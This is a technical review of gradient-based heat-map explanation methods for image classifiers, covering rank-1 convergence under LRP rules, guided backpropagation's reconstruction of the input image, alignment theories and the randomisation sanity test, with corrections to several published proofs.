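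With an overlap of only 0.3 in each of 16 layers, the bound is $2\cdot 0.7^{16} \approx 0.0066$. If two maps are that far apart and each is scaled to sum to one, moving about a third of one per cent of the relevance in one map to other pixels makes it identical to the other map.

The repair also shows that adding the condition "every column sums to one" is enough to make Theorem 1 true. If the columns of the limit matrix sum to one and no two are orthogonal, the smallest overlap between them is positive. Matrices far enough along the sequence then have at least half that overlap, so the product approaches rank 1. The matrices need not converge to a limit if their overlaps have a common positive lower bound.

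The result also has a probabilistic interpretation. *Playing the Network Backward* describes Excitation Backprop, a method that uses the positive rule, as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state until it reaches one it cannot leave. The process starts at a logit and steps down one layer at a time, choosing each input with probability equal to its share. A pixel's score, divided by the logit, is the chance that the process ends at that pixel. If one process starts at the cat logit and another at the dog logit, with an overlap of $o$, their random choices can be coupled so that at each layer they land on the same neuron with probability at least $o$ and continue together from there. The chance that they have not met after $n$ layers is at most $(1-o)^n$.

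An overlap near 0.3 is realistic for a wide dense layer with random weights. If the weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of the smaller of two weights' positive parts, divided by the expected positive part of one weight, is $1 - 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.29$. Two neurons that share many active inputs overlap by about this much, whatever the values of those inputs. Trained weights can overlap more or less than this.

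The bound may be uninformative for a convolutional layer. Each neuron receives input only from a small patch, called its receptive field. If two neurons' fields do not overlap, then $o = 0$ and the bound stays at 2, the largest distance possible. The bound can be tighter for several layers taken together, because receptive fields grow with each layer. A 3×3 convolution extends a neuron's reach by one position in each direction, so on a 7×7 grid neurons at opposite edges first share an input after three such convolutions. Sixt and colleagues similarly describe how 1×1 convolutions, which never mix positions, align the columns only within each position, while overlapping kernels align them across the whole image, though more slowly than dense layers do.

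### What three networks did

Sixt and colleagues measured how close real networks come to rank 1. They tested VGG-16 and the 50-layer classifier ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, the usual image collection for testing heat maps. They also tested a small network, with four convolutional and two dense layers, for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Each result comes from 200 validation images.

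Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, needs no change to the weights. The experimenter picks a layer, replaces its relevance with random numbers from a normal distribution, and runs the backward pass to the input, then repeats this with new random numbers. At each layer along the way, the experimenter computes the cosine between the two relevance vectors. If the matrices in between form a rank-1 product, both vectors become multiples of $c$ and the cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. Comparing the largest singular values of the full matrix product (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) would have been more direct, but the matrices are too large for this to be practical.

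In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute the cosine separately at every position of the grid. A high value means that the channels at that position have a fixed pattern, but the relative strengths of different positions can still vary. The cosine can therefore indicate convergence even when the coarse layout of the map depends on the class.

The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation methods. The z-rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. For the positive rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, which corresponds to an angle of less than a tenth of a degree.

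That is much faster than the bound requires. With an overlap of 0.3 in all six layers, the bound would be about 0.24, and it could be higher because four of those layers are convolutional, where the overlap can be zero. The bound has to cover the worst case, in which the remainders of two columns are concentrated on the two most distant columns below, one on each. In a wide layer, each remainder spreads over hundreds or thousands of columns, whose differences largely average out. For two dense layers with random weights and 4,096 active neurons each, the typical distance is around 0.04, while their bound is 1. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect, but its size in a trained network has to be measured.

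A further test compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between about 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Sixt and colleagues also ran the randomisation test, found the same division between methods, and noted a coding error in an earlier experiment. The test with random classes is the most relevant to users, because it leaves the network unchanged and varies only which output is explained.

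Class insensitivity can easily go unnoticed on ordinary data. As Sixt and colleagues point out, most images in the standard collections contain a single class of object, so a map that marks the one conspicuous object looks right. When a map looks wrong, a user can blame the network, since there is no ground truth to check the map against.

### Why some negative contributions are not enough

Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence to rank 1, but their measurements show that it does not always suffice. The general αβ rule weights the positive shares by α, subtracts the negative shares weighted by β, and requires α − β = 1. With the common setting α = 2, β = 1, the rule still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence remained considerable on ResNet-50 and was weaker on VGG-16. Large enough values prevent convergence, but the maps become noisy.

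A rule with negative entries can still converge, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the first neuron receives a positive contribution from input 1 and a negative one from input 2, and the second neuron receives the reverse. With α = 2 and β = 1, their columns are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). A second identical layer gives (5, −4) and (−4, 5), and a third gives (14, −13) and (−13, 14). The cosine between the two columns goes from −0.8 to −0.976 to −0.997. As the columns approach opposite directions, the matrix product approaches rank 1, and each class's map approaches the other's with the colours reversed.

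The gradient is also affected in the limit of infinite depth. Olivier and Thomas summarise older theorems on products of random matrices whose entries may have any sign. Under two general conditions, the angle between any two rows of the product tends to zero, so the product again converges to rank 1. For wide matrices with independent normal entries, though, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the width, and no image classifier has thousands of layers. The practical difference between the positive rule and the gradient is the speed of convergence, which a theorem about the limit alone does not give.

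DeepLIFT allowed Sixt and colleagues to test the explanation by intervention. This method keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts. For neurons whose activation lies above its value on the reference input, the positive account in the layer below is

$$R^{+}_{l-1} = W_l^{+\top} R^{+}_{l} + W_l^{-\top} R^{-}_{l},$$

where $W_l^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W_l^-$ only the negative ones. The second term carries negative relevance into the positive account, because a negative weight reverses its sign. A corresponding formula governs the negative account. Sixt and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's resistance to convergence to this exchange.

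If that is right, removing the exchange should make the method converge. Without it, the positive account passes only through matrices of positive weights. The negative account passes through non-positive matrices, and the product of any two of these is non-negative. Sixt and colleagues built this version, called DeepLIFT Ablation, and it converged about as fast as the positive rule, though numerical instability made the measurement unreliable in the first layers of ResNet-50. This experiment is the paper's best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it removes the exchange and changes nothing else in the method or the network.

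The repaired theorem does not cover the ablation, because columns of weights need not sum to one. Birkhoff's contraction coefficient, which Olivier and Thomas use in a generalised form, can cover it. This coefficient is below 1 for any matrix whose entries are all strictly positive, whatever the column sums. A matrix that keeps only the positive weights has many zeros, but the product of two wide, dense matrices of this kind usually has none. The argument does not apply to the counterexample, because every power of that matrix contains zeros.

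### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

For two related methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues had only part of a proof. Both start from the observation that a neuron's weights serve partly to cancel noise, so the weights do not show where the signal is. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a neuron has the weights $w = (1, -0.5)$. The method estimates a signal direction, or pattern,

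$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\,w}{w^\top \mathrm{cov}[h]\,w},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Here the pattern is about (1.57, 1.14). The second input has a negative weight but a positive pattern entry, because it usually rises together with the first.

PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns in the backward pass. It converges because of how the patterns are computed. Each pattern comes from multiplying a weight vector by a covariance matrix, which is one step of power iteration, a standard procedure that turns almost any starting vector towards the matrix's dominant direction. In the example, the dominant direction is (1, 1), at 45 degrees, and the multiplication turns the weight vector from −27 degrees to 36. Since this happens to every pattern in a layer, the patterns tend to point the same way. For almost all the pattern matrices of VGG-16, the largest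 singular value was more than six times the second. Sixt and colleagues grant that this may even be desirable, since PatternNet is meant to recover the signal in the data.

PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding pattern entry and uses the products. In the example, they are about (1.57, −0.57). They sum to one, and the formula for $a$ guarantees this for every neuron. The columns of PatternAttribution's matrices therefore sum to one, like those of the positive rule, but they can contain negative entries. A combination with negative coefficients can leave the cone, so the proof by overlap does not apply. Sixt and colleagues report that they tried known results on the singular values of entrywise products but could not use them to prove convergence.

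They offer measurements instead. In VGG-16, the largest singular value stood out more clearly for the entrywise products than for the plain weights. They also checked how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up, since a product approaches rank 1 faster if each layer amplifies what the layer above has already amplified. The alignment made the first direction more dominant at some layers for PatternAttribution, but less dominant for the plain weights. For this analysis they cut the 3×3 kernels into 1×1 pieces, which ignores the mixing of neighbouring positions. The cosine measure showed that PatternAttribution converges on the tested networks, exponentially but more slowly than the positive rule. This is an experimental finding, and a network with other weights could behave differently.

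### Mixed rules and contrastive maps

LRP's proponents recommend composite LRP, which combines rules in one backward pass, usually the z-rule in the dense layers at the top and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. They have a reasonable case. Dense layers make the columns align fastest, and the z-rule, which keeps signs, carries the class information through them. In the convolutional layers, where signed rules give noisy maps, the αβ rule gives cleaner ones.

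The overlap argument suggests that this should partly work. Relevance that differs between classes enters the convolutional layers, where distant neurons share no inputs, so differences between regions can survive. Within a region, the positive rule still makes the columns converge. Tests on VGG-16 support this. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the parameters, the composite maps changed, but mostly in the strength of whole regions, and the details inside each region stayed much the same. The cosine measure showed no convergence in the dense layers, then rose steadily from the point where the αβ rule was applied. A composite map of VGG-16 can thus show a user roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but the user can learn little about that class from the edges and textures marked there.

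ResNet-50 gains less from the mixture. It has a single dense layer at the top, and its last group of convolutions works on a 7×7 grid, where repeated 3×3 kernels soon connect distant positions. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence across the whole image there. Researchers disagree about whether changes under randomisation should decide between methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues warn against treating the randomisation test as a primary criterion (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, 2023). The finding that different classes receive nearly the same map does not depend on that test.

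Contrastive LRP addresses the missing class information by subtracting one map from another. It computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the remaining classes, divides each by its sum, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive differences. The result can look much more specific to a class because the part that both maps share has been removed. Sixt and colleagues object that the underlying maps still converge. For the cat and the spaniel, the difference would be of the order of the 0.000371 reported above. Scaling it up for display makes it visible but doesn't make it a larger part of the explanation. The difference can converge too. In powers of a single matrix, it usually approaches the fixed pattern belonging to the second-largest eigenvalue. In a deep enough network, even the contrastive maps of different classes would therefore differ mainly in sign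 and scale.

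## An approximation in random networks: guided backpropagation redraws the image

The theorem about products of non-negative matrices does not cover guided backpropagation, whose weight matrices keep their negative entries. The method's maps still look almost the same for every class, and they look clean and detailed where plain gradient maps look noisy. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained both facts by analyzing networks with random weights, in which guided backpropagation approximately copies the image into the map and the chosen class has almost no influence on the copy.

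They compared guided backpropagation with the plain gradient and with DeconvNet, an older method by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus. DeconvNet also removes negative values from the backward signal, but it ignores which neurons were active on the way forward. In the small network with two pixels and three hidden neurons, DeconvNet changes the backward signal from (2, −1, 4) to (2, 0, 4) and produces the map (−2, 2), whereas guided backpropagation gave (6, −2). The third neuron dominates DeconvNet's map, although it was inactive and contributed nothing to the logit.

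### Why the filters add up to a picture

The network in the proof has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer that computes the logits. (Nie and colleagues call it a three-layer network because they count the input.) There are $N$ filters, each a list $w_i$ of $p$ weights, and the network applies every filter to every patch $y_j$ of the image. If $V_{ij}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the chosen logit, then

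$$f(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_j V_{ij}\,\max(0,\ w_i^\top y_j) .$$

All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. A filter fires on a patch when $w_i^\top y_j$ is positive. At patch $j$, the three methods compute

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i\ \text{fires}} V_{ij}\, w_i, \qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i\ \text{fires}} V_{ij}^{+}\, w_i, \qquad \text{DeconvNet: } \sum_{i} V_{ij}^{+}\, w_i ,$$

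and each then adds the results for all patches, every one at its own place in the image.

The proof rests on the average of a filter over the cases where it fires, with zero counted in the other cases. Split the filter into a part along the patch and a part perpendicular to it, $w = g\,\hat y + u$, where $\hat y = y/\|y\|$ is the patch scaled to length one. Whether the filter fires depends only on the sign of $g$. The perpendicular part $u$ is independent of $g$ and averages to zero, so only the part along the patch remains:

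$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbb 1(g>0)\big] = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,g)\big]\,\hat y = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|} .$$

The random filters that fire on a patch are a biased sample, so their average points towards the patch, even though a random filter contains no information about the image.

The backward weights determine whether this average remains in the sum over filters. In guided backpropagation, the positive part of $V_{ij}$ also averages $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the sum at patch $j$ is close to $N c^2/(2\pi)$ times $\hat y_j$ when there are many filters. The class affects the sum only through the weights $V_{ij}$, which have the same distribution for every class, so every class gets the same picture. In the plain gradient, $V_{ij}$ is as often negative as positive, so contributions in the direction of the patch cancel those in the opposite direction. DeconvNet uses positive weights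 but includes the filters that did not fire. Random filters average to zero when all of them are included, so no picture forms there either.

Nie and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that guided backpropagation approximately returns $x$, and their Theorem 2 that the other two methods return random noise.

### Equal patches and enough neurons

The derivation gives the sum of the patches, each divided by its length. This division turns both a bright two-pixel patch, (8, 6), and a dim one, (0.8, 0.6), into (0.8, 0.6). To conclude that the map is proportional to the image $x$, the proof assumes that all patches have the same length, and it ignores the borders, where fewer patches overlap. In a photograph the lengths vary a great deal, so the formula predicts a picture with the local brightness removed, in which faint texture in a shadow appears as strongly as the same texture in sunlight.

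The theorem also requires many filters. Nie and colleagues cite a bound in which the number needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $p/\epsilon^2$. They conclude that a layer of 3×3 filters on a colour image, with 27 weights per filter, needs at most a few thousand filters.

A rough calculation shows why small filters help so much. For one patch, the sum over filters has a systematic part of length $Nc^2/(2\pi)$ and a random part of length about $\sqrt{Np}\,c^2/2$, so the ratio of noise to picture is $\pi\sqrt{p/N}$. If each pixel lies in $K$ patches, the picture adds up $K$-fold but the noise only $\sqrt K$-fold. Over a whole image with $d$ input values and $M$ hidden neurons, counting each filter once per patch, the ratio is about

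$$\pi\sqrt{d/M} .$$

A convolutional layer reuses its filters at every position, so it has many hidden neurons for few weights.

This estimate fits most of the experiments. Nie and colleagues drew the networks' weights at random and explained the largest logit for a photograph of a tabby cat. They compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one that applied 7×7 filters at every second pixel.

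| Hidden layer | Input values | Hidden neurons | Estimated noise ÷ picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 150,528 | 3.0 million | 0.7 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 150,528 | 0.8 million | 1.4 |
| Fully connected | 150,528 | 4,096 | 19 |
| Fully connected, smaller image | 12,288 | 70,000 | 1.3 |

With 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat, while DeconvNet and the plain gradient produced noise. With 4,096 fully connected neurons, all three methods produced noise. Adding filters or neurons improved the picture in both kinds of network.

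Nie and colleagues also found that 70,000 fully connected neurons did worse than 64 filters, although by the estimate the two should be about equally noisy. The difference may be due to image size, because the eye can average over more pixels in a larger image, and they had shrunk the image to 64×64 pixels for the fully connected network to save computation. The comparison therefore exaggerates the advantage of local filters at a given number of neurons. But reaching that number without local filters takes far more weights. The 70,000 neurons needed 860 million weights in their first layer, while the 64 filters needed fewer than 10,000.

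### A corrected error and a remaining one

Nie and colleagues thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of Theorem 1. In the earlier proof, they used the distribution of a filter given that it fires, which left out the half of the filters that contribute zero and so doubled the average. They made the same mistake with the backward weights, so the final constant was four times too large. The theorem still holds because the method rescales the finished map, which removes any constant factor.

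The current version contains another slip. It splits the distribution of a filter's contribution into two halves, one for filters that fire and one for filters that don't. The second half should sit entirely at zero. The proof instead spreads it over the plane perpendicular to the patch, as if a filter that does not fire still contributed its projection onto that plane. These projections average to zero, so Theorem 1 is unaffected. But they add to the second moment, the average of $\tilde w\tilde w^\top$, where $\tilde w$ is the filter's contribution:

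$$\text{as in the proof: } c^2 I - \frac{c^2}{2}\,\hat y\hat y^\top, \qquad \text{correct: } \frac{c^2}{2}\, I .$$

For a patch along the first axis with $c=1$, the proof gives second moments of 0.5 and 1 in the two directions, but both should be 0.5.

Theorem 2 uses this quantity to find the variance of the plain gradient. The extra term makes that variance depend on the image, but it vanishes with the correct value. Away from the borders, all pixels of the gradient map then have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other. The conclusion that the map is noise therefore holds without an argument for dismissing the extra term.

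DeconvNet's map is noise with a faint repeating texture, rather than the uncorrelated noise of Theorem 2, but it still contains no picture. The texture arises because the map reuses the same filters at every patch with weights that are positive on average. As a result, values in the same colour channel a whole number of filter steps apart have a correlation of $1/\pi$, about 0.32. Neither this point nor the error in the second moment seems to have a published correction.

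### Pooling and depth

Adding max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation. Pooling sends the backward signal only to the largest value in each window, and that value is zero only if no neuron in the window fired. Inactive neurons therefore rarely receive a signal, and the filters that do are again a biased sample that points towards the patch. When Nie and colleagues added pooling to the random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the other two maps hardly changed. They expect DeconvNet's copy of the image to remain imperfect because pooling also discards some neurons that fired, and they suggest that this causes the odd textures in its maps.

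For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the backward signal reaching the first convolutional layer still consists of independent normal values with mean zero, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. This step neglects the effect of any single weight on whether a neuron fires. But Theorem 1 depends on that effect, because each weight of a firing filter is biased only slightly towards its pixel, and the image comes from adding up these small biases. The same bias occurs in every layer. By the estimate above, two dense layers of equal width are enough to give the backward signal a cosine of about 0.3 with the activations, so its values do not average zero.

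The omission works against the conclusion, because a signal aligned with the activations produces a better copy of the image. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet did reproduce the photograph in fine detail, while the plain gradient produced noise.

### From random to trained weights

Nie and colleagues do not prove a comparable result for trained networks. They give a two-part argument for why guided backpropagation recovers only some of the image in those networks.

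Trained filters cover a small range of directions, so some patches activate none of them. For instance, filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky disappears from the map. Higher layers remove more patches. This part of the argument is plausible, and the experiments below support it.

To explain why the class makes no difference, Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the incoming weights of two neurons, numbers 26 and 44, in the first dense layer of a trained VGG-16. The histograms looked like nearly identical narrow bell curves. They infer that all neurons in this layer have almost the same modified gradient with respect to the image, so combining these gradients in different proportions for different classes doesn't change the heat map.

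The inference fails because a histogram shows how often each value occurs, not which input each value belongs to. The weight lists (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but point in opposite directions. The argument would also imply that the plain gradient doesn't change with the class, since it passes through the same weights, but Nie and colleagues found that it does.

Their experiments are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen logits and measured the distance between the two maps. In both the random and the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. This sensitivity to the choice of logit does not make the gradient informative, because in the random network its maps for two logits are just different samples of noise.

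Nie and colleagues made an adversarial example by slightly changing the pixels of a panda photograph, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, until the trained VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient's map changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produced nearly the same panda image before and after the change, as a method that copies the image would.

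They also mixed trained and random weights in VGG-16. In one experiment they used trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights above it. The guided map lost more of the background as they included more trained convolutional layers. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, using trained weights in the dense layers as well made almost no difference. In the reverse experiment they randomised one layer of a trained network at a time. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Randomising a layer in the third group left much of the background visible, while randomising one in the fifth gave a clean map with no background. The trained filters, especially the early ones, therefore determine which parts of the image appear. Guided maps also resemble the output of a simple edge detector, but the detector marks background edges that the trained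 network filters out.

### RectGrad and a wider class of rules

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposed a stricter filter called RectGrad. It passes a value backward through a neuron only if that value times the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, usually set at a high percentile in each layer. At the input, it multiplies the backward values by the pixel values and keeps the positive scores. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input.

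Kim and colleagues claim that the analysis of Nie and colleagues does not apply to RectGrad because its threshold test depends on a product that is not normally distributed. But normality is only a sufficient condition in that proof, so its absence does not show that RectGrad avoids copying the image. The symmetry argument still works for one layer of random filters. Whether a filter passes the threshold depends only on its component along the patch and on the backward weight, so the components perpendicular to the patch cancel.

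Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, include RectGrad, guided backpropagation and the positive rule in a broader theory. They measure alignment, the cosine between a map and the image. They define a negative filtering rule as one that deletes terms from the ordinary backward pass and so raises the inner product between the signal and the activations it reaches. In the small network, the inner product of the gradient with the input is $5\cdot 2 - 3\cdot 1 = 7$. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative path through the second hidden neuron, which raises the inner product to $6\cdot 2 - 2\cdot 1 = 10$.

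The definition of guided backpropagation does not guarantee better alignment with the input, because a larger inner product can go with a smaller cosine. Suppose the input is (1, 0), and two active neurons with weights (1, 10) and (0.1, 10) receive the backward values 1 and −1. The gradient is (0.9, 0), which points exactly along the input. Guided backpropagation keeps only (1, 10), which is almost perpendicular to the input. The theory therefore needs assumptions about the weights.

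Its Theorem 1 assumes one hidden layer with many neurons whose weights are isotropic (all directions are equally likely), as they are under a normal distribution, for example. Zheng and colleagues state that every negative filtering rule then approximately returns the image. For guided backpropagation and RectGrad, this follows from the symmetry argument, which used the normal distribution only to compute the constant.

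The positive rule deletes individual negative weights instead of whole neurons, which breaks the symmetry. For normally distributed weights, the average positive part of weight $i$, over the cases where the neuron fires, is proportional to $1 + \hat y_i$. The patch (0.8, 0.6) gives (1.8, 1.6), whose entries are nearly equal. The rule then multiplies by the input and gets (1.44, 0.96), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. With many pixels, each $\hat y_i$ is small, so $1 + \hat y_i$ is almost constant and the resemblance to the image comes mainly from the final multiplication.

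### May the normalisation factor be dropped?

These figures for the positive rule follow Zheng and colleagues in leaving out a factor. To write the rule as a filtered gradient times the input, one must multiply each neuron's signal by

$$\gamma_j = \frac{h_j}{\sum_m z_{mj}^+} ,$$

its activation divided by the sum of its positive contributions. They ignore γ on the grounds that software rescales the map to the range from 0 to 1 before display.

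Rescaling can remove a factor common to the whole map, but γ differs from neuron to neuron. Let the input be (1, 1) and the logit the sum of two hidden neurons. The first neuron has weights (10, −9) and the second (0, 1), so both have activation 1. The positive rule assigns relevance 1 to each neuron. The first neuron passes all of it to the first pixel and the second neuron to the second pixel, which gives the map (1, 1). The values of γ are 1/10 and 1. Without them the map is (10, 1), or (1, 0.1) after division by the largest score, so the second pixel loses nine-tenths of its importance relative to the first.

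The factor γ therefore cannot be dropped in general. In wide random layers the effect is probably modest, since each neuron is only one of many contributors, but that needs its own argument or measurement. The repaired rank-1 theorem also requires the columns of the matrices to sum to one, and without γ they no longer do. Conclusions about the simplified rule do not necessarily hold for the positive rule that LRP software computes.

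### Alignment from layer to layer

Zheng and colleagues recognise that they cannot simply repeat the one-layer proof, because after one filtered layer the backward signal is no longer independent of the activations below. Their Theorem 2 uses this dependence. It assumes that the weight vectors in a layer have equal length and are orthogonal to each other, and it compares two signals arriving at that layer, one proportional to the activations and one with independent random entries. The signal proportional to the activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as the random signal does.

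A short calculation gives a slightly stronger result. Let $A$ be the activations, $r$ the signal at the active neurons, and $R = \sum_i r_i w_i$ the result. Since $w_i^\top x = A_i$ for an active neuron, the inner product of $R$ with $x$ equals that of $r$ with $A$. Because the weight vectors are orthogonal, the length of $R$ is the length of $r$ times $\|w\|$. Writing $\alpha$ for the cosine,

$$\alpha(R, x) = \alpha(r, A)\,\frac{\|A\|}{\|w\|\,\|x\|} .$$

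The last fraction does not depend on the signal. Any improvement in alignment above the layer therefore becomes a proportional improvement below it.

The assumptions of the two theorems are hard to combine, though. Theorem 1 needs many more neurons than inputs, and no more than $p$ vectors can be mutually orthogonal in $p$ dimensions. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so the filters cannot all be mutually orthogonal. Zheng and colleagues argue that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. This is true of each pair, but small departures from orthogonality can add up over many pairs.

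Signals proportional to the activations also restore the brightness that the one-layer result removes. For normal weights, the average of $\max(0, w^\top y)\,w$ is $(c^2/2)\,y$, so the patches (8, 6) and (0.8, 0.6) keep their true relative strengths. This agrees with an experiment on a random VGG-16. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from a middle layer's activations instead of a logit and recovered nearly the original photograph.

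They measured alignment on ImageNet images as they replaced the ordinary gradient with a filtering rule, one layer at a time from the top down. Alignment rose with the number of layers replaced for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive rule. Using the activations directly gave the highest alignment. Alignment was much higher with random weights than with trained ones. This may be partly because the random network's weight vectors were nearly orthogonal and similar in length, while the trained network's were less so.

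In the trained network, the maps of a bird kept its edges but lost the leaves and branches around it. Maps backpropagated from middle-layer activations kept the branches but not the colours. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network discards colour in its lower layers and background in its higher ones.

### Three comparisons with earlier theories

Zheng and colleagues claim that their theory predicts the behaviour of these methods better than three earlier explanations. To compare it with the theory of Nie and colleagues, they tested VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights: normal weights, isotropic weights drawn from a ring, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are not isotropic. Normal and ring weights gave similar alignment, while uniform weights did significantly worse and distorted the colours. Zheng and colleagues interpret the earlier theory as predicting that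 normal weights would do better than both alternatives. But Nie and colleagues proved a result for normal weights and made no prediction about others.

A lack of isotropy is also unlikely to explain the poor result with uniform weights. Even in two dimensions, the average of the uniform filters that fire on the patch (0.8, 0.6) points only about 5 degrees away from the patch. The error is usually smaller with more weights per filter, because sums of many independent terms are close to normal. Something else about the uniform condition probably contributed.

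The second comparison concerns the rank-1 theorem. Zheng and colleagues set most weights to zero instead of randomising them. In dense layers they kept only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons, and in convolutional layers only the first row and column of each kernel. The maps lost much more of their content than under randomisation. Zheng and colleagues read this as evidence against the rank-1 account, which they take to imply that no change in the top layers can affect a map. However, in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, convergence is mainly local, so a map can still change when relevance stops reaching some positions. Removing this many weights can cut off many positions, and it also reduces the overlap between columns in the affected layers. The experiment does show that maps insensitive to random weights can still be sensitive to other changes of weights.

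To challenge Binder and colleagues' claim that the insensitivity comes from a few large activations that survive randomisation, they started the backward pass from either the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 per cent of those above zero. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers but were almost the same when it started from high layers, so large activations are not necessary for the familiar picture. The result does not favour alignment over the rank-1 account, though, because any set of starting neurons gives the same pattern if the layers below have nearly converged to rank 1.

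The new theory's advantage is that it covers guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which the theorem about non-negative matrices does not. For the positive rule, both mechanisms can operate at once. RectGrad may behave differently at different thresholds. Zheng and colleagues used the 90th percentile. Kim and colleagues found that, between the 20th and 80th percentiles, RectGrad's maps resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the input, and they used the 98th percentile when they reported sensitivity to the class.

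### Treating the map as a filtered image

Zheng and colleagues propose using these maps as records of the information that reaches a decision rather than as pixel scores. To study a mistake, they start the backward pass from the activations of successive layers and look at what disappears. When the network labelled a photograph of a loupe as a tub, colour and background faded from the maps and a drain came to dominate. When it labelled sunglasses as a CD player, the maps increasingly emphasised the arms of the glasses and a button on them. Both interpretations depend on the viewer's judgement.

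They also feed the map back into the network as if it were an image, after rescaling it to the image's range of values. If $A$ are the features entering the last layer and $v_k$ the weights for class $k$, their measure is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\|v_k A^* - v_k A\|_1}{\|v_k A\|_1} ,$$

with products taken feature by feature and the star marking values computed from the map. A value of 1 means that the map produces the same contributions to the class as the original image. They tested it with guided backpropagation on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 that was 92.47 per cent accurate. The values formed two peaks, one above zero and one below, and the network was right more often for images in the upper peak. Removing low-scoring pixels from the image instead gave a weaker relation to accuracy. That relation improved when they ranked the pixels by the size of their scores and ignored the signs, which fits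 the view that negative scores in these maps are part of a picture and not evidence against a class.

In a last experiment they planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network choose the attacker's class. They compared four kinds, each successful more than 99 per cent of the time, on 5,000 clean and 5,000 altered images. The map alone was usually enough to reproduce the decision for BadNet and Dynamic, which add a distinctive patch, but not for InputAware, whose trigger works only on the image it was made for, or WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture. Heat-map tests that plant only patches therefore cover the easier case, where the evidence is in one place and needs no context.

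## The randomisation test, its verdicts and its own weaknesses

Theory predicts that replacing the weights in a network's later layers will hardly change the heat maps produced by the positive rule and guided backpropagation. The randomisation test checks this directly, but it has its own weaknesses.

### The original verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes. On the digits, a network with two convolutional layers was 99.2 per cent accurate and a fully connected one 98.7 per cent. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. At each stage of the cascade in Inception v3, they replaced a whole block of layers, including its biases and normalisation parameters. They ran the companion test with shuffled labels only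 on the smaller networks.

They calibrated the four similarity measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with maps of random numbers. Each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means that something in the map has survived the randomisation.

The gradient passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores image regions by a weighted sum of the activations in the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a hand X-ray, once with a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones and once with the same network given random weights. The two maps were almost impossible to tell apart. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail the test are unsuitable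 for debugging a model or explaining what it has learned.

They also worked out the maps for two simple models. In a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ itself, so random weights give pure noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between the image and a baseline by the average gradient on the straight line between them. For the linear model this gives each pixel the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which makes the map a noisy copy of the image. (Adebayo and colleagues write half this product, but then the scores would sum to only half the change in the output. The factor disappears when software rescales the map.)

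The second model slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. A one-dimensional version shows why its gradient marks edges even when the filter is random. Take the pixels 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and the filter (1, −3, 1). On the flat stretches the filter gives −1 or −5, which the ReLU sets to zero. Its output is positive only at the fourth pixel, where it gives 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0), which is zero except around the edge.

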